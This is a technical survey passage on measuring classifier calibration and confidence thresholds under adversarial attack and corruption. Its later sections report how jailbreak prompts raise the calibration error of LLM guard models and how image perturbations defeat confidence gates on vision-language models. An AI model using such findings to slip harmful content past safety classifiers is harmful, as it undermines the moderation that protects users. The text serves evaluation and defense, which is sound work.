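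Emde and colleagues found a similar trade-off. On ImageNet, their strongest attack raised the ECE of a standard network from 0.037 to 0.472, but raised the ECE of an adversarially trained network only from 0.090 to 0.143. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarially trained network had a higher ECE without any attack (0.207) than the standard network had under the strongest attack (0.188).

The two best methods in the table have weaknesses that ECE doesn't reveal. Adversarial Attack on Attackers slightly changes the output scores to mislead an attacker who searches by querying the classifier, so its result is little evidence of protection against someone who has the network and can compute gradients.

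Compression scaling moves all confidences into a narrow, high range and mostly keeps their order. This lowers the ECE because the classifier is accurate. A constant confidence of 0.88 would also give this network an ECE near zero, with or without an attack. Obadinma and colleagues expect most errors to stay at the lower end of the new range because raising confidence is slow. But their overconfidence attack reached a mean confidence of 0.996 on the same dataset, so the maximum miscalibration attack probably gives many errors higher confidence than the correct predictions, and compression scaling would keep them higher. An AUROC measured after the defense would show whether this happens, but the comparison of defenses reports only calibration errors.

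*Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that ordinary adversarial training mainly corrects overconfident errors. Its method therefore also trains the network on generated images that the network classifies correctly but with low confidence. The paper reports that this is an effective defense against such attacks.

Good calibration before an attack does not guarantee robustness under attack. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested the confidence that language models state in words. It found that one method of eliciting this confidence gave better calibrated answers than the others but was more vulnerable to attack, as measured by both error rate and change in confidence.

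### Certified bounds on calibration

An attack that a tester hasn't tried could do more damage than those they have. Certification instead aims to calculate the most damage that any attack within a budget could do. Emde and colleagues start from randomized smoothing, which runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image (100,000 in their tests) and combines the outputs. For each image, this gives a radius within which no change can alter the prediction, and lower and upper bounds, $l_i$ and $u_i$, on the confidence. These guarantees hold with a chosen high probability because they are estimated from random samples.

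The worst case for the simple Brier score follows directly. The predictions can't change, so the attacker does most harm by pushing right predictions to their lower bounds and wrong ones to their upper bounds:

$$\text{certified Brier}=\frac1n\Bigl[\sum_{i\,\text{right}}(1-l_i)^2+\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}u_i^2\Bigr]$$

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, each with a confidence of 0.90, and eight are right. Its Brier score is 0.17. If no attack within the budget can move any confidence outside the range from 0.80 to 0.95, the score after an attack is at most 0.21.

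ECE is harder to bound because an attacker can also move predictions between confidence groups, which changes how much the errors within each group cancel. Emde and colleagues treat this as an optimization problem, choosing a group and a confidence for each prediction to make the ECE as large as possible. Their solver finds only an approximate maximum, so they call the result an approximate certificate, and the true maximum may be higher. The argument used for $1-q/K$ gives a strict but looser bound. ECE cannot exceed the average over all predictions of $1-l_i$ for right ones and $u_i$ for wrong ones, which is 0.35 in the example.

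The approximate worst-case ECE grows quickly with the budget, which these tests measure by the Euclidean length of the change. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with the best certified accuracy, the error was 0.11 at a length of 0.05, 0.49 at 0.5 and 0.56 at 1.0. Further training on images altered to maximize the calibration error reduced it to 0.47 at a length of 1.0, but the same approach brought only marginal gains on ImageNet. These budgets are modest, since changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.7. The calibration figures exclude images whose predictions the method cannot certify at the given budget.

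Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, offer a cheaper method for medical images that works on an existing classifier without smoothing or retraining. For each confidence group, they bound the gap between accuracy and confidence under attack by

$$\text{clean gap}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}}+L\,R$$

Here $m$ is the number of images in the group, $\alpha$ the accepted chance of error, $R$ the attack budget and $L$ the fastest rate at which confidence changes with the image. With 100 images and $\alpha=0.05$, the middle term alone is 0.14.

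The bound may not hold exactly, because Fillioux and colleagues estimate $L$ from the gradient at the original image, and confidence may change faster nearby. The middle term also covers only chance variation in accuracy, not predictions that the attack flips. If a prediction's confidence is above 0.5, the attack must lower it to 0.5 before the prediction can flip, but less confident predictions can flip without such a drop.

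In tests with a budget of 0.1, the bound held for 90% to 99% of groups when Vision Transformers classified images similar to their training data. The bound was loose, typically 0.3 to 0.5 from the measured gap. For a ResNet-18, it held for at least 95% of groups on images similar to the training data, but for only 23% to 57% on three datasets whose test images differed from the training images.

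## Using a confidence threshold to reject or flag inputs

Many systems decide what to do by comparing a classifier's confidence with a threshold. A clinic may accept a diagnosis when the confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise send the scan to a radiologist. A chat service may block a message when a classifier puts the probability of harm above 0.5. A change in confidence can therefore change what the system does even if every prediction stays the same.

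### Coverage and the errors that remain

With a threshold $\tau$, a classifier answers when its confidence $c_i$ is at least $\tau$ and declines otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With $r_i$ equal to 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{c_i\ge\tau\},\qquad \text{risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{c_i\ge\tau\}\,(1-r_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{c_i\ge\tau\}}$$

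In the invented case used earlier to explain ECE, 1,000 predictions had confidences of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95. Three thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 280 | 100% | 28.0% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 220 | 80% | 27.5% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 100 | 50% | 20.0% |

Rejecting the 200 least confident predictions hardly helps, because 70% of them are correct, close to the overall accuracy of 72%. Even when the classifier answers only the half of inputs it is most confident about, one answer in five is still wrong.

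A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold moves, and the area under it summarizes the curve in one number. A lower area is better, but the possible range depends on the classifier's overall error rate $e$. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the curve is flat and the area is $e$. If every right prediction has a higher confidence than every wrong one, risk stays at zero until coverage reaches $1-e$, and the area is $e+(1-e)\ln(1-e)$. If every wrong prediction has a higher confidence than every right one, the area is $e-e\ln e$.

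These three areas are 0.50, 0.15 and 0.85 at an error rate of 50%, and 0.10, 0.005 and 0.33 at an error rate of 10%. A corruption that causes more errors therefore raises the area even if confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions as well as before, so the overall error rate should be reported with the area.

### Good ranking and good calibration are different properties

A risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so squaring all of them would leave the curve unchanged but ruin the calibration of a calibrated classifier. The earlier classifier with a constant confidence of 0.80 was perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers.

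Conversely, a threshold can work well on a poorly calibrated classifier. Suppose a classifier with 80% accuracy has a confidence of 0.99 on every right prediction and 0.97 on every wrong one. Its mean confidence is 0.986, and its ECE with the usual 15 groups is 0.186. A threshold of 0.98 still rejects every wrong prediction and keeps every right one.

Operators with labeled data from the conditions of use can look for the threshold that gives an acceptable risk, and then only the ranking matters. Without such data they have to take the confidences at face value. Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ and asking a person costs $h$. Answering is cheaper on average if $(1-c)L<h$, which means

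$$c>1-\frac{h}{L}$$

If a wrong diagnosis costs $500 and a review costs $50, the confidence threshold for review is 0.9. This threshold is right only if predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are correct nine times in ten.

Temperature scaling can correct the calibration, but in a two-class task it doesn't change how images rank by confidence, so it cannot improve the risk-coverage curve. With more classes, it can change the ranking of some images. A threshold chosen on clean data can still fail under shift after temperature scaling. In Ferdous's test of Qwen2-VL, the average stated confidence was still 0.87 in the most severe low light, where accuracy was 22%, so a threshold of 0.8 would probably have accepted most of the wrong answers. A tester should report coverage and risk for every test condition at the threshold chosen on clean data, since either can change without the other.

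### Measuring rejection under attack

A classifier that may decline can answer an attacked image correctly, answer it wrongly or give no answer. In a 2018 conference submission, Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed reporting two rates at each confidence threshold. The success rate is the share of clean inputs that the classifier answers correctly, and the failure rate is the share of attacked inputs that it answers wrongly. A declined input counts as neither a success nor a failure.

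Raising the confidence threshold lowers both the success rate and the failure rate. For example, a threshold of 0.5 might give 93% success and 60% failure, while a threshold of 0.9 might give 85% and 25%. Plotting one rate against the other gives a success-fail curve, which an operator can use to choose an acceptable trade-off. A classifier that rejects every input has a failure rate of zero, but the curve shows that its success rate is also zero.

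Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, compare classifiers at a single threshold rather than averaging over all thresholds as the AUROC does. They set the threshold using only clean images, so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of those it would have classified correctly. They argue that losing many correct answers on clean images would be unacceptable.

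They then measure a thresholded robust error:

$$\text{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,\;c(x_i+\delta)\ge\tau}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_i+\delta)\ne y_i\}}{\sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{c(x_i+\delta)\ge\tau\}}$$

The numerator counts the images that an attacker can cause to be misclassified with confidence above the threshold. The denominator counts the images that can pass the threshold, whether or not the attacker changes them. If 950 of 1,000 images can pass and 380 can become confident errors, the thresholded robust error is 40%, while the failure rate over all 1,000 images is 38%. With a threshold of zero, the formula gives one minus the ordinary robust accuracy.

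Thresholded robust error doesn't penalize a classifier for declining to classify an attacked image. This suits a face-recognition gate, where a refusal only sends the visitor to a guard. It suits a self-driving car less well, because an attacker who can make the car's classifier decline every road sign has already done harm. If the thresholded robust error is 40%, the other 60% may include refusals as well as correct answers, so a tester should also report how often an attack can force a refusal.

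The threshold is also uncertain. Stutz and colleagues set it on 1,000 held-out test images. If a network classifies 900 of them correctly, the 1% limit allows it to reject nine of those, and on new images the share of correctly classified images it rejects could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%.

### Why the attack must maximize confidence in a wrong class

An ordinary attack raises the log loss, which means lowering the probability of the true class. If the classifier uses a confidence threshold, it may reject the resulting errors. For example, an attack could alter an image with ten possible classes in two ways. The first gives the true class a probability of 0.01 and each of the other nine 0.11. The second gives the true class 0.25, one wrong class 0.70, and the other eight a total of 0.05. The first has the higher log loss, but a threshold is more likely to reject it because its highest probability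 is only 0.11.

The first version has a log loss of 4.6 and the second only 1.4, so an ordinary attack prefers the first. But its confidence is 0.11, and any sensible threshold stops it. The second passes a threshold of 0.6. The attacker should therefore look for the largest probability of any wrong class:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{k\ne y}\;p_k(x+\delta)$$

In a two-class task the two aims coincide, because the wrong class gets whatever the true class loses.

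Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library for testing attacks, notes that an attacker working on a single image doesn't need to know the exact threshold if it is at least 0.5. The attacker can just maximize the model's confidence in a wrong class, because a class with a probability above 0.5 is always the prediction, and the highest confidence the attacker can reach will pass the threshold if any lower one would.

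A tester who reuses altered images from an ordinary robustness test may overstate how well a threshold works. The saved probabilities come from attacks that were not designed to get past a threshold, so in this case the tester has to run new attacks.

### Training a network to be unsure about altered images

In ordinary adversarial training, the log loss rewards high confidence on every altered image within the budget. Stutz and colleagues suggest that this is why the resulting robustness often fails to carry over to larger or different changes. Training does not specify how confident the classifier should be beyond the budget, and high confidence does not make sense for arbitrary inputs.

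Their alternative, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, teaches the network to become unsure as an image moves away from the original. Half of each batch is clean. For the other half, the developer runs the attack on wrong-class confidence and trains on the altered images with a softened target:

$$\tilde{y}=\lambda\,\text{onehot}(y)+(1-\lambda)\frac1K,\qquad \lambda=\Bigl(1-\min\bigl(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\bigr)\Bigr)^{\rho}$$

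Here $\text{onehot}(y)$ gives the true class a probability of 1 and the others 0. The experiments use $\rho=10$. With ten classes, the target for the true class is then 1 on an unaltered image, 0.41 when the change uses a tenth of the budget, and about 0.10, nearly the same as for the other classes, when it uses half or more. Label smoothing also softens targets, but by the same amount for every image.

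A simple problem in the paper shows how this can avoid a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Two points lie exactly $\varepsilon$ apart and belong to different classes. An attacker can move either point onto the other, so ordinary adversarial training trains the network to predict both classes at the same location. The best the network can do is predict the more common class everywhere and get the other one wrong. With the softened targets, the target for a point moved by $\varepsilon$ gives both classes equal probability. This does not outweigh the clean label at that location, so the network can classify both points correctly.

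The word "calibrated" is used loosely in the method's name. The method lowers confidence as an input gets further from a clean image, so that a threshold can reject altered images. It does not aim to make confidence equal accuracy, and the main evaluation measures errors after thresholding rather than ECE.

### Choosing the worst attack for each image

Many papers list the error rate under each of several attacks and treat the highest as the worst case. Goodfellow shows why this can be far too optimistic. Suppose a test set has two images, and one attack fools the classifier only on the first image while another fools it only on the second. The error rate is 50% under each attack, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each image succeeds on both. With $n$ images and $n$ attacks that each fool the classifier on a different image, the error rate is $1/n$ under each attack and 100%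 when the attacker picks the best attack for each image.

The tester should therefore combine the attacks image by image before computing the average. For a classifier with a threshold, the tester keeps the wrong prediction with the highest confidence for each image. Goodfellow points out that this assumes an attacker who can try several attacks before choosing one. Attackers with their own copy of the classifier usually can, unless they see the image too late to try more than one.

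*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* reports tests on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, using seven attacks with 84 restarts in total. The thresholded robust error of the paper's method was 23.6% under the strongest single run and 39.1% when the worst result was taken for each image. For ordinary adversarial training, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. The new method therefore led by 28.5 points on the first measure and 16.9 on the second.

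Stutz and colleagues take the gap between 23.6% and 39.1% as a sign that their network is harder to attack, but the gap also makes the 39.1% less reliable. If the extra runs kept finding new errors, a longer search would probably find more. The 56.0% is likely to be closer to its true value.

### What the thresholds achieved

The next table gives the thresholded error in percent, using the worst result for each image under each kind of attack. "Standard" is adversarial training on half clean and half attacked images, and "calibrated" is the new method. TRADES is another form of adversarial training, and the researchers used an existing TRADES network instead of training their own. All three kinds of network were trained with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value, or about 8/255.

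| Test condition | SVHN, standard | SVHN, calibrated | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, calibrated | CIFAR-10, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.5 | 6.7 | 13.2 |
| Largest change 0.03 (as in training) | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 | 43.5 |
| Largest change 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 81.0 |
| Euclidean length 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 | 70.9 |
| Sum of changes 24 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 | 96.9 |
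| Number of changes 10 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 | 36.9 |
| Corruption | – | – | 16.2 | 8.5 | 15.0 |

The advantage is clearest against attacks that limit the change in a way the training did not, for example by its Euclidean length. Under the attack used in training, the calibrated network did slightly worse than the standard one on CIFAR-10 and much worse than TRADES, although the TRADES network was about ten times as large. When the attacker could change each pixel value by twice as much, every CIFAR-10 network failed on at least 81% of the images that could pass the threshold.

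Thresholding also helped on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the calibrated network's error from 10.1% to 6.7%, but the standard network's only from 16.6% to 15.5%. If each threshold rejected exactly 1% of correct predictions, it removed about 37% of the calibrated network's errors and about 9% of the standard network's. The calibrated network's confidence therefore separated errors from correct predictions better on clean images, at least at the low end of its confidence range.

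Another test used random noise altered to raise the network's confidence. The standard CIFAR-10 network accepted 75% of these meaningless images, while the calibrated network accepted none.

### When a threshold makes a system less reliable

An attack can defeat a confidence threshold without changing the predicted class. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, measured the effect of such attacks on the risk-coverage curve of EfficientNet, an image classifier. Under their strongest attack, about 20% of EfficientNet's most confident predictions were wrong. They give the example of a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attack could change which applicants get loans without changing any predicted class.

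*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* extended this to models that answer questions about images. It tested four models on three sets of questions, changing the images by at most 8/255 while keeping the written answer unchanged. The area under the risk-coverage curve rose from 0.30 to 0.80, averaged over 60 combinations of model, question set and confidence measure.

Half the answers in each test were wrong by design, so a random ranking would give an area of 0.50 and the worst possible ranking about 0.85. The attacked confidences gave 0.80, which means they ranked most wrong answers above most right ones. A user who accepted only the most confident answers would have done much worse than one who picked answers at random.

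The researchers also simulated a gate that accepts an answer only if its confidence passes a threshold. They set the threshold so that the gate accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images, then kept it fixed. In the worst case, for the model InternVL on questions about which objects appear in a picture, the attack changed 84.8% of the wrong answers from rejected to accepted. That attack targeted a different confidence measure from the one the gate used.

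The researchers then adjusted the results to each model's usual error rate. Without a gate, 89.5% of InternVL's answers to these questions were right. On clean images, the gate raised the accuracy of accepted answers to 96.1%. The attack lowered that accuracy to 65.4%, or to 42.8% when it targeted the gate directly. Direct attacks made the gate worse than no gate in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

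These figures are for a strong attacker, who can compute the model's gradients, control the image and tell which answers are wrong. An attacker who does not know the right answers can still lower high confidences and raise low ones. When the researchers tried this on two confidence measures, the AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46, which is still worse than chance. It fell to nearly zero for most measures when the attacker knew the answers.

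A second, independently trained model can check the answers instead, but its protection depended on the attacker having no access to it. The checking models had an average AUROC of 0.66 on clean images, 0.57 under attack when the attacker had no access to them, and 0.29 when the attacker could also compute their gradients.

### Guard models and rare harmful messages

A guard model is a classifier that flags harmful messages going into or out of a chatbot. It has two classes, so its confusion matrix has four cells, and the threshold on the probability of harm determines which column each message falls in. Harmful messages are usually rare, so overall accuracy is almost useless.

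In an invented case, a service handles one million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. The guard model flags 1% of the harmless ones. It detects 90% of harmful messages in ordinary use, but only 60% when users disguise them:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, ordinary use | 900 | 100 |
| Harmful, under attack | 600 | 400 |
| Harmless, in both conditions | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Accuracy falls only from 98.99% to 98.96%, while the number of missed harmful messages rises from 100 to 400. A model that flagged nothing would have a higher accuracy, 99.90%.

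ECE is no more sensitive, because the 300 additional misses would change the ECE over all messages by less than 0.001 even if the model passed them with full confidence. A tester has to look at the harmful messages separately, starting with the detection rate.

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. If $\pi$ is the share of harmful messages in the traffic, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false alarm rate, then

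$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)a}$$

In the invented case, precision is 8.3% in ordinary use and 5.7% under attack, so more than nine in ten flags are false alarms. Benchmarks contain a far higher proportion of harmful messages. In a test set that is half harmful, the detection and false alarm rates from ordinary use would give a precision of 98.9%.

The usual summary for guard models, F1, combines precision and detection:

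$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of harmful messages that the model flags, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. In ordinary use, the invented model has an F1 of 0.94 on the half-harmful test set and 0.15 on the service's real traffic. A benchmark F1 is therefore of little use for judging a deployment unless the tester also reports the detection and false alarm rates, which an operator can use to compute precision for any share of harmful messages.

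The probabilities need the same correction. Suppose a guard model is calibrated on the half-harmful test set and gives a message a 0.9 probability of harm, which means odds of 9 to 1. On the service, only 1 in 1,000 messages is harmful. If harmful and harmless messages each look the same as they did in the test set, the odds become 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. An operator who blocks everything above 0.5 would block this message, even though its score is about 100 times too high.

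### How well guard models are calibrated

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models built on language models. On ordinary benchmarks, the six that can classify users' prompts had average ECEs between 14.4% and 28.5%. The researchers then used about 600 jailbreak prompts, which people or programs had written to get around a chatbot's safety training.

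On these prompts, the ECE of the six models ranged from 34.9% to 69.3%, averaging about 51%. All nine models can classify chatbots' responses, and their ECE on responses to the same prompts was much lower, from 12.1% to 30.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the disguised prompts differ more from the training data than the responses do. A disguised request may look harmless even when the response is plainly harmful.

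The first version of Llama Guard had an ECE of 69.3%, which must reflect many errors. ECE is at most $1-q/K$ for a classifier with accuracy $q$ and $K$ classes, so with two classes, Llama Guard's accuracy was at most 61%. If it was overconfident throughout, its accuracy was at most 31%.

The best model, WildGuard, had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9% on the jailbreak prompts. Liu and colleagues cite this as a warning that a strong classifier can still be unreliable, and they describe guard models as overconfident. But an F1 of 92.8% for the harmful class implies an error rate of at most 13.4%, whatever the mix of classes. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate, so at least 21.5 points would have to come from underconfidence. Either WildGuard was mostly underconfident on these prompts, or the two figures come from different sets of predictions. The signed gap between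 confidence and accuracy would have shown which.

Temperature scaling reduced the ECE on jailbreak prompts by less than four points for five of the six models and raised it slightly for the other. It could not have caught any more harmful prompts, because it leaves each prediction unchanged. Contextual calibration, which can change predictions, measures how strongly a model leans toward "safe" or "harmful" when given an empty message, then corrects for that. It reduced the ECE for five of the six models, including Llama Guard 2, where the ECE fell from 59.6% to 35.0%.

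This result depends on the make-up of the test sets. WildGuard gives an empty message a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction pushes its predictions strongly toward "harmful". On two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, its ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2% and from 6.3% to 0.1%. On an OpenAI benchmark where 69% of the prompts are safe, its ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. When a test set has no safe prompts, any shift toward "harmful" improves ECE, and the test can't measure the false alarms that the shift would cause.

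### Estimating the risk before the response is complete

Most guard models classify a finished message, although a chatbot's first few words may lead to either a harmless or a harmful response. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate, while a chatbot is still writing a response, the probability that the response will turn out harmful. The model's inputs are the user's prompt and the probabilities the chatbot gave to its possible next words or word parts at each step so far.

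To create the training targets, the researchers stopped a chatbot after 5 to 15 steps and had it complete the response 16 times from there. A separate judge model labeled each completion as safe or harmful. The target was the fraction labeled harmful, such as 0.25 for 4 of the 16. ProbGuard then learned to predict this fraction without generating the completions.

Across three chatbots and three sets of prompts, ProbGuard's average Brier score was 79.6% lower than the best existing method's, and its average ECE was 71.9% lower. For one chatbot and prompt set, its Brier score was 0.014, compared with 0.115 for the strongest alternative, and its ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.098.

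These Brier scores are not comparable with ordinary ones because they compare the prediction with a proportion instead of a 0 or 1, which removes most of the unavoidable uncertainty. The comparison also favors ProbGuard, because it learned to predict the same kind of target used in the test, while most of the other guard models learned to label text as safe or harmful. The targets come from a judge model, so a good score shows agreement with that judge, including any mistakes it makes.

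The calibration results come from ordinary dataset prompts. For six kinds of jailbreak attack, Huang and colleagues report the attack success rate instead of calibration. It was at most 1% when ProbGuard could stop the chatbot after ten steps. The attacks used 200 harmful requests, so this result measures detection. A guard that stopped every response would have an attack success rate of 0%, so an operator also needs the false alarm rate on harmless messages at the same threshold.

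## Building and reading a confusion matrix for each test condition

A guard model can make only two kinds of error, while a classifier with ten classes can make 90, one for each pair of differing true and predicted classes. The tester has to find which of these errors a test condition has made more common.

### From counts to a difference matrix

For each test condition, the tester counts the images $N_{ij}$ that belong to class $i$ and that the classifier predicted as class $j$. Dividing each row by its total gives the confusion rates, and subtracting the clean rates gives a difference matrix:

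$$R_{ij}=\frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_k N_{ik}},\qquad D_{ij}=R_{ij}^{\text{condition}}-R_{ij}^{\text{clean}}$$

In an invented test, a classifier sorts 900 photographs of vehicles, first clean and then in fog. Each cell shows the clean count and the fog count:

| True class | Images | Predicted car | Predicted van | Predicted truck | Predicted bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 400 | 380 → 300 | 12 → 16 | 4 → 80 | 4 → 4 |
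| Van | 200 | 10 → 10 | 180 → 136 | 8 → 52 | 2 → 2 |
| Truck | 200 | 2 → 2 | 10 → 6 | 180 → 188 | 8 → 4 |
| Bus | 100 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 5 → 29 | 92 → 68 |

Each row of the confusion matrix needs to be divided by its total before the rows are compared, because the classes differ in size. The test set has four times as many cars as buses. In fog, the most common error by count is calling a car a truck, which happens 80 times, but this affects only 20% of the cars, while 29% of the buses are called trucks.

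The next table gives the difference matrix for fog, in percentage points, and for two further conditions:

| Condition | True class | Car | Van | Truck | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Car | −20 | +1 | +19 | 0 |
| | Van | 0 | −22 | +22 | 0 |
| | Truck | 0 | −2 | +4 | −2 |
| | Bus | 0 | 0 | +24 | −24 |
| Blur | Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Van | +25 | −26 | +1 | 0 |
| | Truck | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
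| | Bus | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Noise | Car | −18 | +7 | +5 | +6 |
| | Van | +6 | −17 | +6 | +5 |
| | Truck | +5 | +7 | −18 | +6 |
| | Bus | +6 | +5 | +7 | −18 |

Each row adds up to zero, because an image that leaves one cell must enter another in the same row. Accuracy is similar in fog (77%) and noise (75%), but the errors are quite different.

In fog, the classifier labels more images from every class as "truck", so the whole truck column is positive. Only 188 of its 349 "truck" predictions are correct, and the precision of that prediction has dropped from 91% to 54%. A list of accuracies by class would hide this drop, because accuracy on trucks rises from 90% to 94%. As in the guard-model case, precision also depends on how common each class is.

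Under blur, the classifier labels 30% of vans as cars but still labels only 3% of cars as vans. The "car" column has a large positive total here too, but it comes from a single cell. This one-way confusion suggests that blur has moved vans across the boundary toward cars without moving the cars, so a different decision threshold between the two classes might recover some of the vans. If both error rates had risen, the blur would more likely have removed the details that distinguish the two classes.

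Under noise, every diagonal cell falls by about the same amount and the errors spread evenly along each row. Accuracy has dropped across all classes, so correcting a single class or pair of classes would not help much.

The baseline can be a matrix of human responses instead of the clean matrix. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) compared networks with people on altered photographs by subtracting one group's matrix from the other's. On photographs with distorted shapes, the networks did worse than people overall but better on a few categories, such as gorillas and baboons.

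Before comparing published matrices, a reader should check whether the rows represent the true or predicted classes. Some papers put the predicted classes in the rows, and dividing each row by its total then gives precision instead of confusion rates.

### Absorbing classes in real tests

Severe corruption often leads a classifier to assign images from many classes to the same one. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme et al., 2018) compared how people and three networks sorted degraded photographs into 16 categories. Under strong noise, a ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle. Under phase noise, which scrambles the image in a different way, it favored "dog" and "bird". People spread their answers fairly evenly across the categories under all the distortions.

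Geirhos and colleagues summarize this with the entropy of the predictions, $-\sum_j s_j\log_2 s_j$, where $s_j$ is the share of images predicted as class $j$. With 16 equally common categories, the entropy is 4 bits if the classifier predicts all of them equally often and 0 if it predicts only one. Entropy changes little when the predictions are moderately skewed. In the invented fog test, with the four classes weighted equally, it falls only from 2.00 to 1.90 bits, although "truck" now takes 42% of the predictions instead of 25%. Comparing each class's predicted share with its true share shows the skew more clearly.

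Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*. In the heaviest fog, the network labeled 25.5% of images "geyser", though only 0.2% belonged to that class. They suggest that fog looks like the steam around a geyser. The skew matters when a network adapts itself to new images. A common method, which adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident, raised the share of "geyser" predictions to 99.3% in this case.

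Evidence from CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, also points to the corruption itself as the cause. In *Panda*, Deng, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that every type of corruption they tried on CIFAR-10 moved CLIP's predicted class shares further from the true ones. They then cut corrupted images into patches and shuffled the patches, which destroys the objects but keeps the corruption. Subtracting the average internal representation of these shuffled images brought the predicted shares closer to the true ones and raised average accuracy from 59.0% to 61.6%. The gain is modest, so the skew toward certain classes probably explains only part of the lost accuracy, or the method removes only part of the skew.

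### Confidence in each cell

A second matrix of the same shape shows how confident the classifier was in each kind of prediction:

$$\bar c_{ij}=\frac{1}{N_{ij}}\sum_{n:\;y_n=i,\;\hat y_n=j} c_n$$

Here $y_n$ is the true class of image $n$, $\hat y_n$ the predicted class and $c_n$ the confidence. Robuscope, the web tool from Fraunhofer IKS, prints this matrix next to the confusion rates. Its sample report for CIFAR-10 includes these pairs:

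| Error | Mean confidence | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cat called a dog | 68% | 16.8% |
| Dog called a cat | 65% | 9.8% |
| Bird called a deer | 67% | 8.5% |
| Automobile called a truck | 78% | 6.4% |
| Airplane called a ship | 79% | 5.6% |

The classifier gets about 34% of cats wrong, and 49.1% of those errors are cats called dogs. Among all its errors, its mean confidence is highest, at 90.7%, when it calls a dog a ship, which happens much less often. The report strongly advises the user to address this.

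That advice may be premature. The pair is not among the ten most frequent confusions, so its rate is at most 5.1%, and its cell could contain only one or two images. Average confidence varies most in cells with few images, so the highest of up to 90 averages will often come from one of them. If confidences within a cell have a standard deviation of 0.2, their mean has a standard error of 0.015 with 168 images and 0.14 with two.

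A mean confidence of 68% can also hide confident errors. CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 images per class, so 16.8% of cats is 168 images. If 40 of them had a confidence of 0.95 and the other 128 had 0.60, the mean would still be 68%, but this cell could contain far more confident errors than the dog-to-ship cell. Printing the number of errors above the operating threshold in each cell avoids both problems.

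A calibrated classifier should still get one in ten of its predictions at 0.9 confidence wrong, so confident errors don't prove miscalibration. To check calibration, the tester has to compare mean confidence with the fraction correct across all the predictions in a column, right and wrong. If the 349 "truck" predictions in the invented fog test, 54% of which were correct, had a mean confidence of 0.80, their signed confidence gap would be 0.80 − 0.54 = +0.26.

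### How many images a cell needs

A confusion rate is a proportion, so its standard error depends on the number of images in the row:

$$\text{SE}(R_{ij})=\sqrt{\frac{R_{ij}(1-R_{ij})}{N_i}}$$

For a rate of 16.8% among 1,000 cat images, the standard error is 1.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 14.5% to 19.1%. With 30 images per class, the minimum that Fraunhofer IKS recommends, the standard error would be 6.8 points. A test that small can detect a severe fault but can't rank the class pairs.

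The formula fails for nearly empty cells. One error in 1,000 images gives a rate of 0.1%, but an exact 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.6%. If a cell is empty, the true rate may still be as high as about $3/N_i$, which is 0.3% for 1,000 images and 10% for 30. Readers can't judge this uncertainty from a cell that shows only "0%" or "90.7% confidence", so each cell needs to include its count.

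For a corruption, the tester uses the same images in both conditions, which makes the differences more precise. If $b$ images of a class enter a cell and $c$ leave it, the change is $(b-c)/N_i$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{N_i}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N_i}}$$

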